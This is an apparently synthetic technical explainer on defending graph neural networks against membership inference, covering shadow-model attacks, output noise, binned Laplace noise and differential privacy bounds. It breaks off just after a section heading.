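# Output noise and neighbourhood perturbation as defences against inference attacks on graph neural networks

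## How a graph model answers a query and what the answer reveals

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that predicts something about a node in a network from the features of that node and its neighbours. GNNs are used in recommender systems, fraud detection and the analysis of social and biological networks, and the underlying networks are often private. A trained GNN's answers can reveal parts of its training data, and an attempt to learn private facts from those answers is called an inference attack.

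Two defences require little computation and leave the trained model unchanged. Output perturbation alters the answer before release, usually by adding random noise. Neighbourhood perturbation alters the set of neighbours from which the model computes the answer. Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021) proposed defences of both types in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, and their comparison remains the best-known direct test. Why either defence might work depends on how a GNN computes an answer and what an attacker can infer from it.

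### From graph to posterior

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Cora, a small dataset used in most experiments on this subject, has 2,708 research papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes and has a feature vector of 1,433 zeros and ones that record which words appear in its abstract. Node classification means predicting the class of an unlabelled node.

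An ordinary classifier would use the paper's own words and nothing else. A GNN also draws on the papers at the other end of each citation link, and it does so in layers. Write $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector that represents node $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $x_i^{(0)}$ the raw features, and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ for the nodes that share an edge with $i$. Each layer computes

$$z_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\left(x_i^{(\ell-1)}, \{x_j^{(\ell-1)} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\right), \qquad x_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{TRANSFORM}\left(z_i^{(\ell)}\right).$$

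The aggregation pools the node's vector with those of its neighbours. The transformation typically multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a nonlinear function. At the last layer, $L$, the model computes

$$y_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z_i^{(L)} W\right),$$

where $W$ is another learned matrix and the softmax turns a list of arbitrary numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. The vector $y_i$ is the posterior: one probability for each class.

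Architectures differ mainly in how they aggregate. The graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a weighted sum, giving neighbour $j$ of node $i$ the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of edges at node $i$. A simplified version, SGC, uses the same sum without the nonlinear function. The graph attention network (GAT) learns a separate weight for each edge. GraphSAGE averages over a random sample of neighbours and keeps the node's own vector separate from that average.

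The first layer of a GNN brings in the queried node's direct neighbours, and the second brings in their neighbours. An $L$-layer GNN's answer therefore depends on the $L$-hop neighbourhood, which is all nodes within $L$ edges of the queried node. Most models in this literature have two layers.

### Who counts as a member

In the transductive setting, the model trains on the whole graph, including the features and edges, but not the labels, of the nodes it will later classify. In the inductive setting, the model trains on a subgraph and later classifies nodes outside that subgraph.

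Asking whether a node was in the training data makes sense in the inductive setting, where members are the nodes of the training subgraph and all other nodes are non-members. In transductive training, every node is present. *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* (Yıldırım and Khosla, 2026) calls node membership "ill-defined" in this case, and *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2021) calls attacks on it "trivial". *Graph Transductive Defense* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers a narrower question that still makes sense in this setting. An attacker can try to find out which nodes' labels were used in training, although this is different from learning whether a person is present in the data.

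Membership can be sensitive even when the features are harmless. Olatunji and colleagues imagine a researcher who trains a GNN on the friendship graph of COVID-19 patients. Even if the model uses no medical features, anyone who can identify its members has a list of infected people. Revealing non-membership can also cause harm. In an example from Yıldırım and Khosla, a company trains a model on the applicants it has shortlisted as potential executives, so an attacker who identifies an employee as a non-member can infer that the employee was not shortlisted.

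### One query, and the two places to intervene

Suppose a query service runs a two-layer GNN, and a user asks for the class of node $v$. The model computes its answer from the features of $v$ and all nodes within two hops, along with the edges among them. The service returns only a posterior, say 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for three classes. Security researchers call this black-box access.

An operator who does not want to retrain can change the neighbourhood before the computation or the posterior after it. Changing the neighbourhood can alter the answer substantially, even though the model's weights are fixed. In *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, Khosla (2026) ran the same trained GCN on Cora once with all edges and once with none. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two posteriors, which is zero when they are identical, exceeded 0.5 for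 29% or 36% of nodes, depending on how the training graph was sampled. Removing some edges at query time might therefore hinder an attacker, but it might also make a prediction less accurate.

The effect of discarding neighbours depends on who supplies them. In the set-up of He, Wen and colleagues, the user sends either the node's features alone, which they call a 0-hop query, or the node together with its 2-hop subgraph. Olatunji and colleagues also assume that the user submits the neighbourhood. If the operator then discards some neighbours, this changes the posterior returned to the user but hides no edges, because the user already has them.

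In other services, only the operator has access to the graph. He, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, consider a transductive model to which the user sends only a node's identifier. Wu, Long and colleagues (2021), in *LinkTeller*, use the example of an internet company in which one division has data on user behaviour and another has the social network. The first division sends node features to the second and gets predictions back, but the edges must stay with the second. In both settings, the operator controls the whole neighbourhood and must keep the edges secret, and the user cannot directly see which neighbours entered the computation.

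### Four kinds of inference attack

An attacker uses membership inference to determine whether a given node was in the training set, and link inference, or link stealing, to determine whether an edge joins two given nodes. He, Jia and colleagues base link inference on the observation that linked nodes tend to receive similar posteriors. In property inference, the attacker estimates a fact about the whole training graph, such as its density or the share of nodes with some attribute. In model copying, or model extraction, the attacker uses a model's answers to recover its parameters or build a substitute that behaves like it.

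Olatunji and colleagues designed their defences against membership inference, and the standard attack of that kind deserves a closer look.

### The shadow-model attack

An attacker who sees a top probability of 0.93 in the posterior of node $v$ cannot tell whether that value is typical of members or of all nodes, because the attacker has no examples from the target model with known membership. Shokri and colleagues addressed this problem for ordinary classifiers. In their method, the attacker trains a shadow model, an imitation of the target whose members the attacker knows, and studies that instead.

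Olatunji and colleagues applied the method to GNNs. The attacker begins with a graph that resembles the target's training graph and splits its nodes into a training part and a held-out part. The attacker then trains a shadow GNN on the training part, using the target's posteriors as labels, which requires one query to the target per training node. Training on the true labels instead requires no queries and gave almost the same attack performance.

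Next the attacker runs the shadow GNN on all the nodes in both parts and collects the posteriors, labelling those from the training part 1, for member, and those from the held-out part 0, for non-member. The attacker then uses the labelled posteriors to train a second, much simpler model, a binary classifier that takes a posterior as input and returns a membership score. In the 2021 experiments, this classifier was a small three-layer network.

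The attacker then queries the target with the node of interest, $v$, and whatever neighbourhood of $v$ is available, and feeds the returned posterior to the classifier. This neighbourhood may differ from the one used in training. Olatunji and colleagues tested two settings. In "train on subgraph, test on full", the attacker has the entire graph, including edges between members and non-members, but does not know which part was used for training. In "train on subgraph, test on subgraph", no edge joins a member to a non-member, so the attacker's neighbourhoods are exactly those of the training graph.

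The attacker does not need to know much about the target, so keeping its architecture or data source confidential is not much of a defence. A GCN shadow model generally worked well even when the target had another architecture, except for GraphSAGE targets on the two smallest datasets. With the target trained on Cora and the shadow on CiteSeer, another citation graph, attack precision (the share of flagged nodes that really are members) held up. Recall (the share of members that the attack finds) fell by 13% to 16% for three of the four architectures and stayed level for GraphSAGE. He, Wen and colleagues found that changing the shadow dataset made even less difference. Their strongest attack on a GraphSAGE model trained on Cora was right for 76.7% of nodes with a Cora shadow and 77.5% with a CiteSeer one, where guessing would give about 50%.

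### Scoring an attack

The attack classifier returns a score, and the attacker calls a node a member when the score reaches some threshold $\tau$. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members whose score reaches the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members whose score does. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, sums up all thresholds at once. It equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Membership advantage is the gap between the two rates. Khosla reports it at the threshold that suits the attacker best:

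$$\mathrm{Adv} = \max_{\tau}\left(\mathrm{TPR}(\tau) - \mathrm{FPR}(\tau)\right).$$

An attack that flags 60% of members and 25% of non-members has an advantage of 0.35 at that threshold.

A stricter measure is the share of members an attack finds when its false positive rate is fixed at a low value, usually 1% or 0.1%. Random guessing finds 1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, consider this the most relevant measure in practice, because an attacker who acts on the result wants few false positives. It can also distinguish between attacks with similar AUROCs. Two of the attacks they ran against a GCN on Cora had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.81, but at a false positive rate of 1%, one found 8% of the members and the other found 16%.

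These numbers depend on the attack and the model. Lassila and colleagues also ran classifier attacks of the 2021 type, strengthened with several shadow models, against a GCN on the photo-sharing graph Flickr and a GraphSAGE model on the citation graph PubMed. The attacks had an AUROC of about 0.50 on both targets. Their own attack, which compares losses across shadow models and takes the neighbourhood into account, reached 0.60 and 0.63 on the same targets. The Flickr result differs from the 2021 experiments, in which a GCN on Flickr was clearly vulnerable to the simple classifier, so the way the target was trained presumably matters. An AUROC of 0.5 shows only that one attack failed, and the posteriors may still contain information that another attack could use.

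### What gives members away

Confidence is the more familiar signal. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each training node's correct class, so the largest probability in a member's posterior tends to be high. He, Wen and colleagues gave their attack classifier only the two largest probabilities from each posterior, without the class names, and the attack still worked.

A graph model can also be more confident about a non-member because of its neighbours. The non-member's 2-hop subgraph may contain members, and aggregation mixes their features into the model's answer. He, Wen and colleagues suspect that this is why their attack produced more false positives when they queried the model with the subgraph than with the node alone.

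The other signal is the correlation between the posteriors of neighbours. Olatunji and colleagues defined a node's homophily as the fraction of its direct neighbours that share its membership status, and computed it once with the true statuses and once with those the attack predicted. On Flickr, for all four architectures, the predicted homophily was high for a large share of nodes, so the attack tended to assign a node and its neighbours the same status. Because the attack classifier has no access to the edges, this agreement can only come from similarity between the neighbours' posteriors.

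This correlation is only loosely a signal, because the attack classifier handles one posterior at a time. It helps the attacker where members are next to other members, as they often are when a training set comes from one region of a graph, but it causes errors at the border, where members are next to non-members. Against GraphSAGE, the attack often identified a member correctly but also labelled its non-member neighbours as members. Against GAT, it mislabelled whole neighbourhoods.

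A further experiment supports this. When Olatunji and colleagues trained GraphSAGE with smaller samples of neighbours (5 at each layer instead of 25 and 10), the attack's AUROC fell on both Cora and Flickr. They attribute the drop to noisy neighbourhoods, which make the posteriors of neighbouring nodes less alike. The neighbourhood defence applies the same idea at query time, to a model that is already trained.

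### Leakage without overfitting

Overfitting is the usual explanation for membership leakage in ordinary classifiers. A model that has memorised its training data performs much better on members than on non-members, and its answers reveal the difference. Overfitting does not fully explain the leakage in GNNs, so training more carefully may not be enough to prevent it without also changing the model's answers.

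Olatunji and colleagues tested the explanation by deliberately overfitting four GNNs on Flickr. Attack precision and recall were lower than for normally trained models in every architecture except GAT. The overfitted GCN and SGC gave most nodes, both members and non-members, a top posterior probability above 0.8, which may explain the drop because high confidence did not distinguish the two groups.

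These were extreme models, however. The overfitted GCN classified 13% of test nodes correctly, about what random guessing among Flickr's seven classes would achieve. The experiment shows that a large gap between training and test accuracy can occur alongside weaker leakage, but it is weaker evidence about the moderate gaps of models that someone would deploy.

He, Wen and colleagues found an apparently opposite result, a strong correlation between overfitting and attack accuracy. For GraphSAGE with 2-hop queries, attack accuracy was 0.637 on the social network Lastfm, where the overfitting gap was 0.164, and 0.700 on Citeseer, where the gap was 0.261. But the comparison is across datasets that also differ in density, number of features and number of classes, all of which Olatunji and colleagues connect with leakage. Niu and colleagues, who studied label membership in the transductive setting,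 also name overfitting as one of the main causes of leakage.

Khosla's test, the most careful so far, holds the trained model fixed and varies only the edges available at query time. Withholding all edges often lowered membership advantage while the accuracy gap stayed the same or grew. For a GCN on PubMed, making the full graph available could shrink the gap while the advantage stayed level or rose. Khosla concludes that the gap is an incomplete proxy for membership risk, which seems the right reading of the older results as well. Overfitting contributes to leakage, but an operator cannot infer from a small gap that a GNN is safe to query, so there is still reason to modify the answers themselves.

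### What a defence costs

Any change to the answers also affects honest users. Olatunji and colleagues measure the damage in two ways. Let $Q$ be the set of queries, $y_i$ the true posterior for query $i$ and $y_i^*$ the released one. Label loss is the share of queries whose predicted class the defence changes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left(\arg\max y_i \neq \arg\max y_i^*\right).$$

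Label loss counts all changed predictions, whether or not the original was correct, so a label loss of 0.1 does not necessarily mean that accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

Confidence distortion is the average distance between $y_i$ and $y_i^*$. The distance is that of Jensen and Shannon, which compares each posterior with the midpoint of the two, $m = (y + y^*)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(y, y^*) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(y^* \,\|\, m)}.$$

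With logarithms to base 2, the distortion ranges from 0, for identical posteriors, to 1. If the service releases 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 in place of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the predicted class stays the same, so the label loss is zero, but the distortion is about 0.15. A user who needs only the class would not notice the change, but one who ranks cases by probability or feeds the posterior into another model would. Olatunji and colleagues also interpret lower distortion as making it harder for an attacker to tell that a defence is in place.

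## Adding random noise to the outputs

The simplest output defence adds random noise to each posterior just before release. For every query, the operator draws one number per class from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it to that class's probability. The results may be negative and rarely sum to one, so the operator sets negative values to zero and divides every value by the new total. For example, if the true posterior is 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the draws are −0.12, +0.25 and −0.15, the noisy values are 0.58, 0.45 and −0.05, and the user receives 0.56, 0.44 and 0.

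The operator can also add the noise one step earlier, to the logits, which are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. The softmax accepts any numbers, so the noisy logits don't need clipping. *Sampling Attacks* (Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) proposed this for ordinary classifiers. The method shrinks any logit vector longer than a bound $S$ to length $S$, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$ to each entry. The bound limits how far one record can move the answer, which a formal privacy guarantee requires. The method works on any trained model, but a user who repeats a query can average the noise away.

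Noise with a given σ has different effects on logits and on probabilities. With two classes, a small change δ in the gap between the logits moves a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is 0.25δ at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.01δ at $p = 0.99$. Logit noise therefore changes confident probabilities very little. It still protects them better than that small change suggests, because an attacker who takes the logarithm of the ratio of two released probabilities recovers the difference between two noisy logits, with the noise at full size. The protection depends on how large σ is relative to the spread of the logits.

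### How much the attack loses

Suppose the attacker looks only at the model's confidence, meaning the largest probability in the posterior. Let confidence average 0.90 for members and 0.80 for non-members, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. Write Δ for the difference between the averages, $s$ for the standard deviation within each group and Φ(x) for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Independent noise adds its variance to that of each group, so

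$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2(s^2+\sigma^2)}}\right).$$

Without noise, the attack's AUROC is Φ(0.71), or 0.76. Noise with σ = 0.2 lowers it to Φ(0.32), about 0.62. Lowering it further takes much more noise: σ = 0.55 for an AUROC of 0.55, and σ = 2.8 for 0.51, even though the probabilities only range from 0 to 1.

The calculation ignores clipping, even though a normal distribution centred on 0.90 would put a sixth of members above 1. It also assumes that the attacker ignores the rest of the posterior. With two classes, the second probability is one minus the first, so releasing the noisy values without renormalising gives the attacker two noisy readings of the same number. Combining them raises the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.66.

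Farokhi and Kaafar (2020) proved in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* that a model leaks less membership information as Gaussian noise increases, although they added the noise to the model's parameters rather than its outputs.

### Who bears the cost

Noise changes the predicted class when the runner-up overtakes the leader. In a two-class contest with gap $m$ between the probabilities, this happens when the difference between the two draws exceeds $m$. That difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so

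$$P(\text{class changes}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

With σ = 0.2, the chance is about 2% at $m = 0.6$ and 36% at $m = 0.1$. Renormalising does not help, because dividing every entry by the same total preserves their order.

The noise therefore mostly changes labels that the model already predicted with low confidence. These more often belong to non-members, so a defence that protects members mostly affects people who query non-members. If the AUROC example has two classes, a typical member with confidence 0.90 has a gap of 0.8 and a 0.2% chance of a changed label. A typical non-member with confidence 0.80 has a gap of 0.6 and a 1.7% chance, about seven times as high.

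Accuracy falls by less than the share of labels that the noise changes, because predictions with a small margin are often already wrong. If the probabilities are well calibrated and there are two classes, the leading class is right with probability $(1+m)/2$, and switching to the other class lowers expected accuracy by $m$. The 36% chance of a switch at $m = 0.1$ therefore lowers expected accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and the 1.7% chance at $m = 0.6$ lowers it by one point.

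Noise changes the predicted label more often when there are more classes, because each class gets its own noise draw and any one of them can overtake the leader. The Reddit graph that Olatunji and colleagues used has 41 classes. If the leading class had a probability of 0.70 and the other 40 shared the rest equally, noise with σ = 0.2 would push any given one of them above the leader in 0.7% of queries. Across all 40, the label would change in about 12% of queries.

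An operator can prevent noise from changing the predicted label by choosing the label from the clean scores. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) describes such a defence for models that detect security flaws in code. It chooses the label first, then replaces the largest logit with zero and adds Gaussian noise. Users who need only the label are unaffected, but the probabilities become much less useful, and the label is released unprotected.

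### Gaussian or Laplace

Much of the published evidence, including the 2021 comparison on graphs, concerns Laplace noise. Its density is $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|x|/b}$, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its standard deviation is $b\sqrt{2}$, so Laplace noise with scale $b = 0.5$ has about the same standard deviation as Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.71$.

Laplace and Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation change labels at similar rates when the gap between two classes is small. At a standard deviation of 0.2, Laplace noise changes the label in 33% of cases with a gap of 0.1 and 2.2% of cases with a gap of 0.6, compared with 36% and 1.7% for Gaussian noise. Laplace noise's heavier tails matter when the noise is small and the gap is large. At a standard deviation of 0.1 and a gap of 0.6, Gaussian noise changes about one label in 90,000 and Laplace noise about one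 in 1,850. The choice between them matters more for which formal guarantee an operator can claim.

The noise scales used in the literature vary widely. Olatunji and colleagues used scales from 0.1 to 5 on posteriors, and *GraphTheft* (2024), a study of graph models adapted through learned prompts, uses scales up to 8. A probability with noise of scale 5 added is nearly meaningless by itself.

Much smaller amounts of noise have a measurable effect when added to logits. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, added Laplace noise to the logits of language models they had fine-tuned to flag unsafe conversations or users in distress. Noise scales up to 0.1 lowered the attack's AUROC by 2 to 5 points out of 100 and the models' accuracy by less than one point. At a scale of 0.5, the AUROC against the smallest model fell from 87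 to 70, still well above guessing. These were two-class text models, and the amount of noise required differed from model to model, so a GNN operator cannot use these figures to choose a scale.

### Binned Laplace noise

Olatunji and colleagues used independent Laplace noise on every class as a baseline. They proposed binned Laplace noise (LBP) to limit the damage when there are many classes. For each query, the operator

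1. shuffles the entries of the posterior;
2. divides them into ψ groups, or bins;
3. draws one number per bin from a Laplace distribution with scale β, and adds it to every entry in that bin;
4. puts the entries back in their original order and releases them.

They tried two, three and four bins, and found that two gave a good balance between privacy and label loss.

LBP needs less noise in the sense that it needs fewer draws, but each entry still receives noise of the full scale β. Sharing draws makes the predicted label less likely to change. If the two highest-scoring classes share a bin, they receive the same noise and keep their order. With seven classes in bins of four and three, this happens for 43% of queries. Sharing also reduces the number of independent chances for another class to overtake the top one. In the 41-class example, a large enough draw for any one of the other 40 classes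 could change the label, and this happened in 12% of queries. With two bins and one Gaussian draw of the same scale for each, all the classes outside the top class's bin rise or fall together, and the figure drops back to 0.7%.

LBP saves less noise when there are few classes. On PubMed, which has three, LBP and independent noise left the attack with nearly the same precision at a label loss of 0.1, and Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the small number of classes is the reason.

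### What shared noise leaves exposed

The shared draw has a drawback, which follows from the procedure by simple algebra. (What follows is a derivation, not a measured attack.) If classes $i$ and $j$ are in the same bin, which received the draw η, then

$$y_i^* - y_j^* = (y_i + \eta) - (y_j + \eta) = y_i - y_j.$$

The noise leaves differences between values in the same bin unchanged. The attacker does not know the bins, which change from query to query, but large noise can reveal them. With two bins, the released values form two separate groups whenever the two noise draws differ by more than 1, because true probabilities lie between 0 and 1. This happens in about 27% of queries at β = 0.5 and 76% at β = 2.

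Suppose the true posterior over six classes is 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Classes 1, 4 and 6 share a draw of −1.90, and classes 2, 3 and 5 share a draw of +0.85, which are ordinary values for β = 2. The service releases

$$-1.30,\quad 1.05,\quad 0.95,\quad -1.85,\quad 0.88,\quad -1.88.$$

An honest user wrongly concludes that class 2 is the most likely. An attacker notices that the values clump into two bins and subtracts the smallest value in each bin from every value in it. Classes 1, 4 and 6 become 0.58, 0.03 and 0, and classes 2, 3 and 5 become 0.17, 0.07 and 0. These add up to 0.85, and the true values must add up to 1, so the attacker has 0.15 left to share out, with every class in a bin getting the same amount. Each bin has three classes, so class 1 can gain at most 0.05, and its true probability must lie between 0.58 and 0.63. The attacker has recovered the right class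 and a good estimate of the confidence from the same output.

The recovery is most precise for confident posteriors, whose smallest entries are close to zero. Members tend to have such posteriors. Recovery gets harder as β shrinks, because the clumps overlap and many groupings fit the released values. Clipping would also destroy much of the structure, but the published procedure does not include it.

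The experiments on LBP used shadow-model attacks that did not involve looking for the bins. Niu and colleagues tested it against attacks on label membership in the transductive setting, using a shadow model trained on the same nodes as the target. Under LBP, the attack on a GCN had an AUROC of only 0.51 on Cora and on CiteSeer. The GCN's accuracy was 83% on Cora and 69% on PubMed, compared with 87% and 84% under their own defence, which involves retraining the model. LBP clearly works against the standard attack, with a noticeable loss of accuracy, but these results provide little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows how the noise was made.

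### Noise scaled to the query

Uniform noise treats all answers alike, although some presumably reveal more than others. Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, proposed a method called DynaNoise that gives confident answers more noise. It measures confidence by entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log k$ when $k$ classes share it equally. The risk score for a query $q$ and the variance of its noise are

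$$R(q) = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log k}, \qquad \sigma(q)^2 = \sigma_0^2\left(1 + \lambda R(q)\right).$$

An answer with a risk score of zero gets only the base variance, $\sigma_0^2$, and a larger λ makes the noise grow faster with risk. The operator adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma(q)^2$ to each logit, divides the logits by a temperature $T > 1$ to flatten the posterior, and applies the softmax. With λ = 2, a posterior of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 has a risk score of 0.27 and gets noise with a standard deviation of $1.24\sigma_0$. A more confident posterior of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a risk score of 0.90, which raises the standard deviation to $1.67\sigma_0$.

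Forough and Haddadi tested DynaNoise on two image datasets and one film-review sentiment dataset, but not on graphs. The table gives the model's accuracy and the percentage of membership guesses that were correct, which would be 50% for random guessing. The confidence attack classifies an example as a member if the model's top probability exceeds 0.9. The likelihood-ratio attack compares the example's loss with losses from shadow models.

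| Dataset | Accuracy, before → after | Confidence attack, before → after | Likelihood-ratio attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% → 78.1% | 61.2% → 50.1% | 61.0% → 53.4% |
| ImageNet-10 | 79.6% → 79.6% | 58.2% → 53.2% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| SST-2 | 86.4% → 86.1% | 51.6% → 50.0% | 53.6% → 50.2% |

The accuracy figures are impressive, but it is doubtful how much of the protection comes from the noise. Flattening every posterior pushes most top probabilities below 0.9, so an attack with a fixed threshold of 0.9 fails even if the order of the examples is intact. An attacker could lower the threshold. When Forough and Haddadi varied the settings one at a time, the base variance and λ had little effect on the attacks, and the temperature had a larger one. The likelihood-ratio attack was also not adapted to flattened outputs, because its shadow models had no defence.

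*MLCapsule* (2018), a system for running a provider's model on the customer's own machine, contains an earlier defence with the same risk score but no randomness. It replaces the posterior $P$ with $(1 - cR)P + cR\,T$, where $T$ here is the class shares in the training data and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. On an image classifier with 100 classes, the attack's AUROC fell from 0.97 to about 0.5 as $c$ approached 0.5, and no predicted labels changed. At $c = 0.5$, if the remaining probability is spread evenly, a top probability of 0.80 becomes 0.53 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.51, so confident answers look similar. They still differ slightly, and no noise hides the difference from an attacker who knows the formula. Predicted labels are guaranteed to stay the same only if the classes are equally common, as they are in that dataset. Otherwise, the mixing can change a close prediction to the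 more common class.

Entropy also has a weakness as a measure of risk. Hughes and colleagues used a separate classifier, trained on other data, to find examples that are hard to classify, and their attack worked best on those. On the easiest tenth, it came much closer to guessing. In a test on posts from a depression forum, restricting the attack to hard examples raised its AUROC from between 0.61 and 0.65 to 0.87. The attack does better on hard examples because any competent model is confident about an easy one, so confidence there reveals little about whether the example was in the training data. If a model gives 0.70 to the correct class of an example where similar models give 0.30, it was probably trained on that example. Entropy cannot identify such cases because it depends on one model's output alone, and DynaNoise would add more noise to a harmless 0.98 than to this 0.70. A better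 risk score would need to compare the model with others trained without the example. Another option is to compute the noise by optimisation, as *MemGuard* (2019) does to mislead an attack classifier.

### Noise or fewer features

Instead of adding noise to the outputs, an operator could give the model fewer parameters. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) compared the two defences for linear regression and found their trade-offs between privacy and prediction error "essentially equivalent". The result depends on a very specific setting, in which the features and errors are Gaussian, the model has more parameters than training examples and fits those examples exactly, and the attacker knows the output distributions for members and non-members and uses them optimally.

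In this setting, the outputs for both groups average zero and differ only in variance. For a member, the model returns the memorised training value, whose variance does not depend on the number of features. For a non-member, once there are enough features, the variance shrinks as more are added. The attacker therefore guesses "member" when the output is far from zero. An operator can close the gap in variance by training on fewer features, which raises the variance for non-members, or by adding noise to non-members' outputs. Tan and colleagues plot the two curves to show that these methods are equivalent, and their formulas also explain why. With either method, the prediction error is a constant plus the average variance of non-members' outputs, and the attacker's advantage depends on that same variance, so the source of the variance makes little difference.

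In this result, noise is added only to the outputs for non-members, so the operator must check membership at every query. Ordinary output noise is added to every output and is less effective. In the case that Tan and colleagues plot, with 100 training examples and 3,000 features, their formulas give a membership advantage of about 0.67 for a typical query without a defence. Adding enough noise to the outputs for non-members alone reduces this to zero. Adding the same noise to all outputs reduces it only to about 0.16, with the same error on new data.

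That case is also an odd test of usefulness, because the undefended model's mean squared error is 2.00, the same as always answering zero, which would leak nothing. The equivalence holds in the formulas, but it is weak evidence about a GNN that classifies well. It also does not cover the neighbourhood defence, which also reduces the inputs, but after training, when the model has already learned to rely on them.

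## What output noise must look like to guarantee privacy

An operator can choose a noise scale by experiment, raising it until an attack fails. The 2021 comparison by Olatunji and colleagues reports results of this kind, which show how much noise defeats one particular attack. With differential privacy, the operator instead calculates the most that any one record could change the model's output, then the noise needed to hide a change of that size from every attacker, including one who knows the defence. For the posterior of an ordinary GNN, this noise is large enough to make the output useless, so most of the research is on ways to reduce the noise needed.

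### One record, one answer

A randomised algorithm $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The privacy budget ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If $S$ is the set of outputs that lead an attacker to guess "member", the definition limits the attack's true positive rate to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate, plus δ. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker can find at most 1.65% of members if ε = 0.5 and 55% if ε = 4. At ε = 8, the limit exceeds 100%, so it does not constrain the attack. The guarantee also covers anything computed from the output later, so clipping and renormalising a noisy posterior do not weaken it.

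The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, the greatest distance that one record can move the output. The classical Gaussian mechanism adds independent noise to each entry with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1.$$

Without further knowledge of the model, the operator must assume that one training record could change a posterior from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), a distance of √2. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives σ ≈ 13.7, while the posterior's entries lie between 0 and 1. With two classes, this noise would change the predicted label in 48% of queries even if the model were completely certain.

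The formula is somewhat wasteful. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact condition. In terms of the ratio $r = \Delta/\sigma$, it is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right) \le \delta + e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{r}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right),$$

which also works for ε of 1 and above. In this example it lowers σ to about 9.9, and the certain model still changes its label 47% of the time.

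A guarantee needs a proven bound on how far one record can move the output. A sensible model would probably not swing from one certainty to another because of one record, but proofs exist only for simple models. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) uses one for linear classifiers with a strictly convex loss and regularisation of strength λ. If the inputs have length at most 1, replacing one of $N$ training examples moves the logits by at most $2\sqrt{2}/(N\lambda)$. With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.01, that is 0.028, a fiftieth of √2, and the required σ falls to 0.27. Deep networks do not meet the proof's assumptions, and neither does SGC, the linear GNN. The proof allows only one training example to change, but removing a node from the graph also changes the aggregated features of its neighbours.

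### The cost of further queries

Each answer can reveal more about the same record. If each answer satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, $k$ answers together satisfy $(k\varepsilon, k\delta)$-differential privacy. A hundred answers at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ therefore have a total $\varepsilon$ of 50, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

*Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar et al., 2022) proves a better bound for Gaussian noise. Together, $T$ answers reveal at most as much about membership as a single answer with sensitivity $\sqrt{T}\,\Delta$. To keep the protection constant, σ must therefore grow with the square root of the number of queries. In the example, σ rises from 13.7 for one query to 137 for 100 queries and 1,370 for 10,000.

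Their result also bounds membership advantage directly:

$$\mathrm{Adv} \le 2\,\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{T}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

For one query with σ = 13.7, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.04, while the general bound that follows from ε = 0.5 is 0.24. An operator who wanted only to keep the advantage below 0.24 could therefore use σ ≈ 2.3, which is still more than twice the full range of a probability. This guarantee is weaker, because at a false positive rate of 1% the best attacker could find about 4% of members instead of 1.65%.

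### Voting among separately trained models

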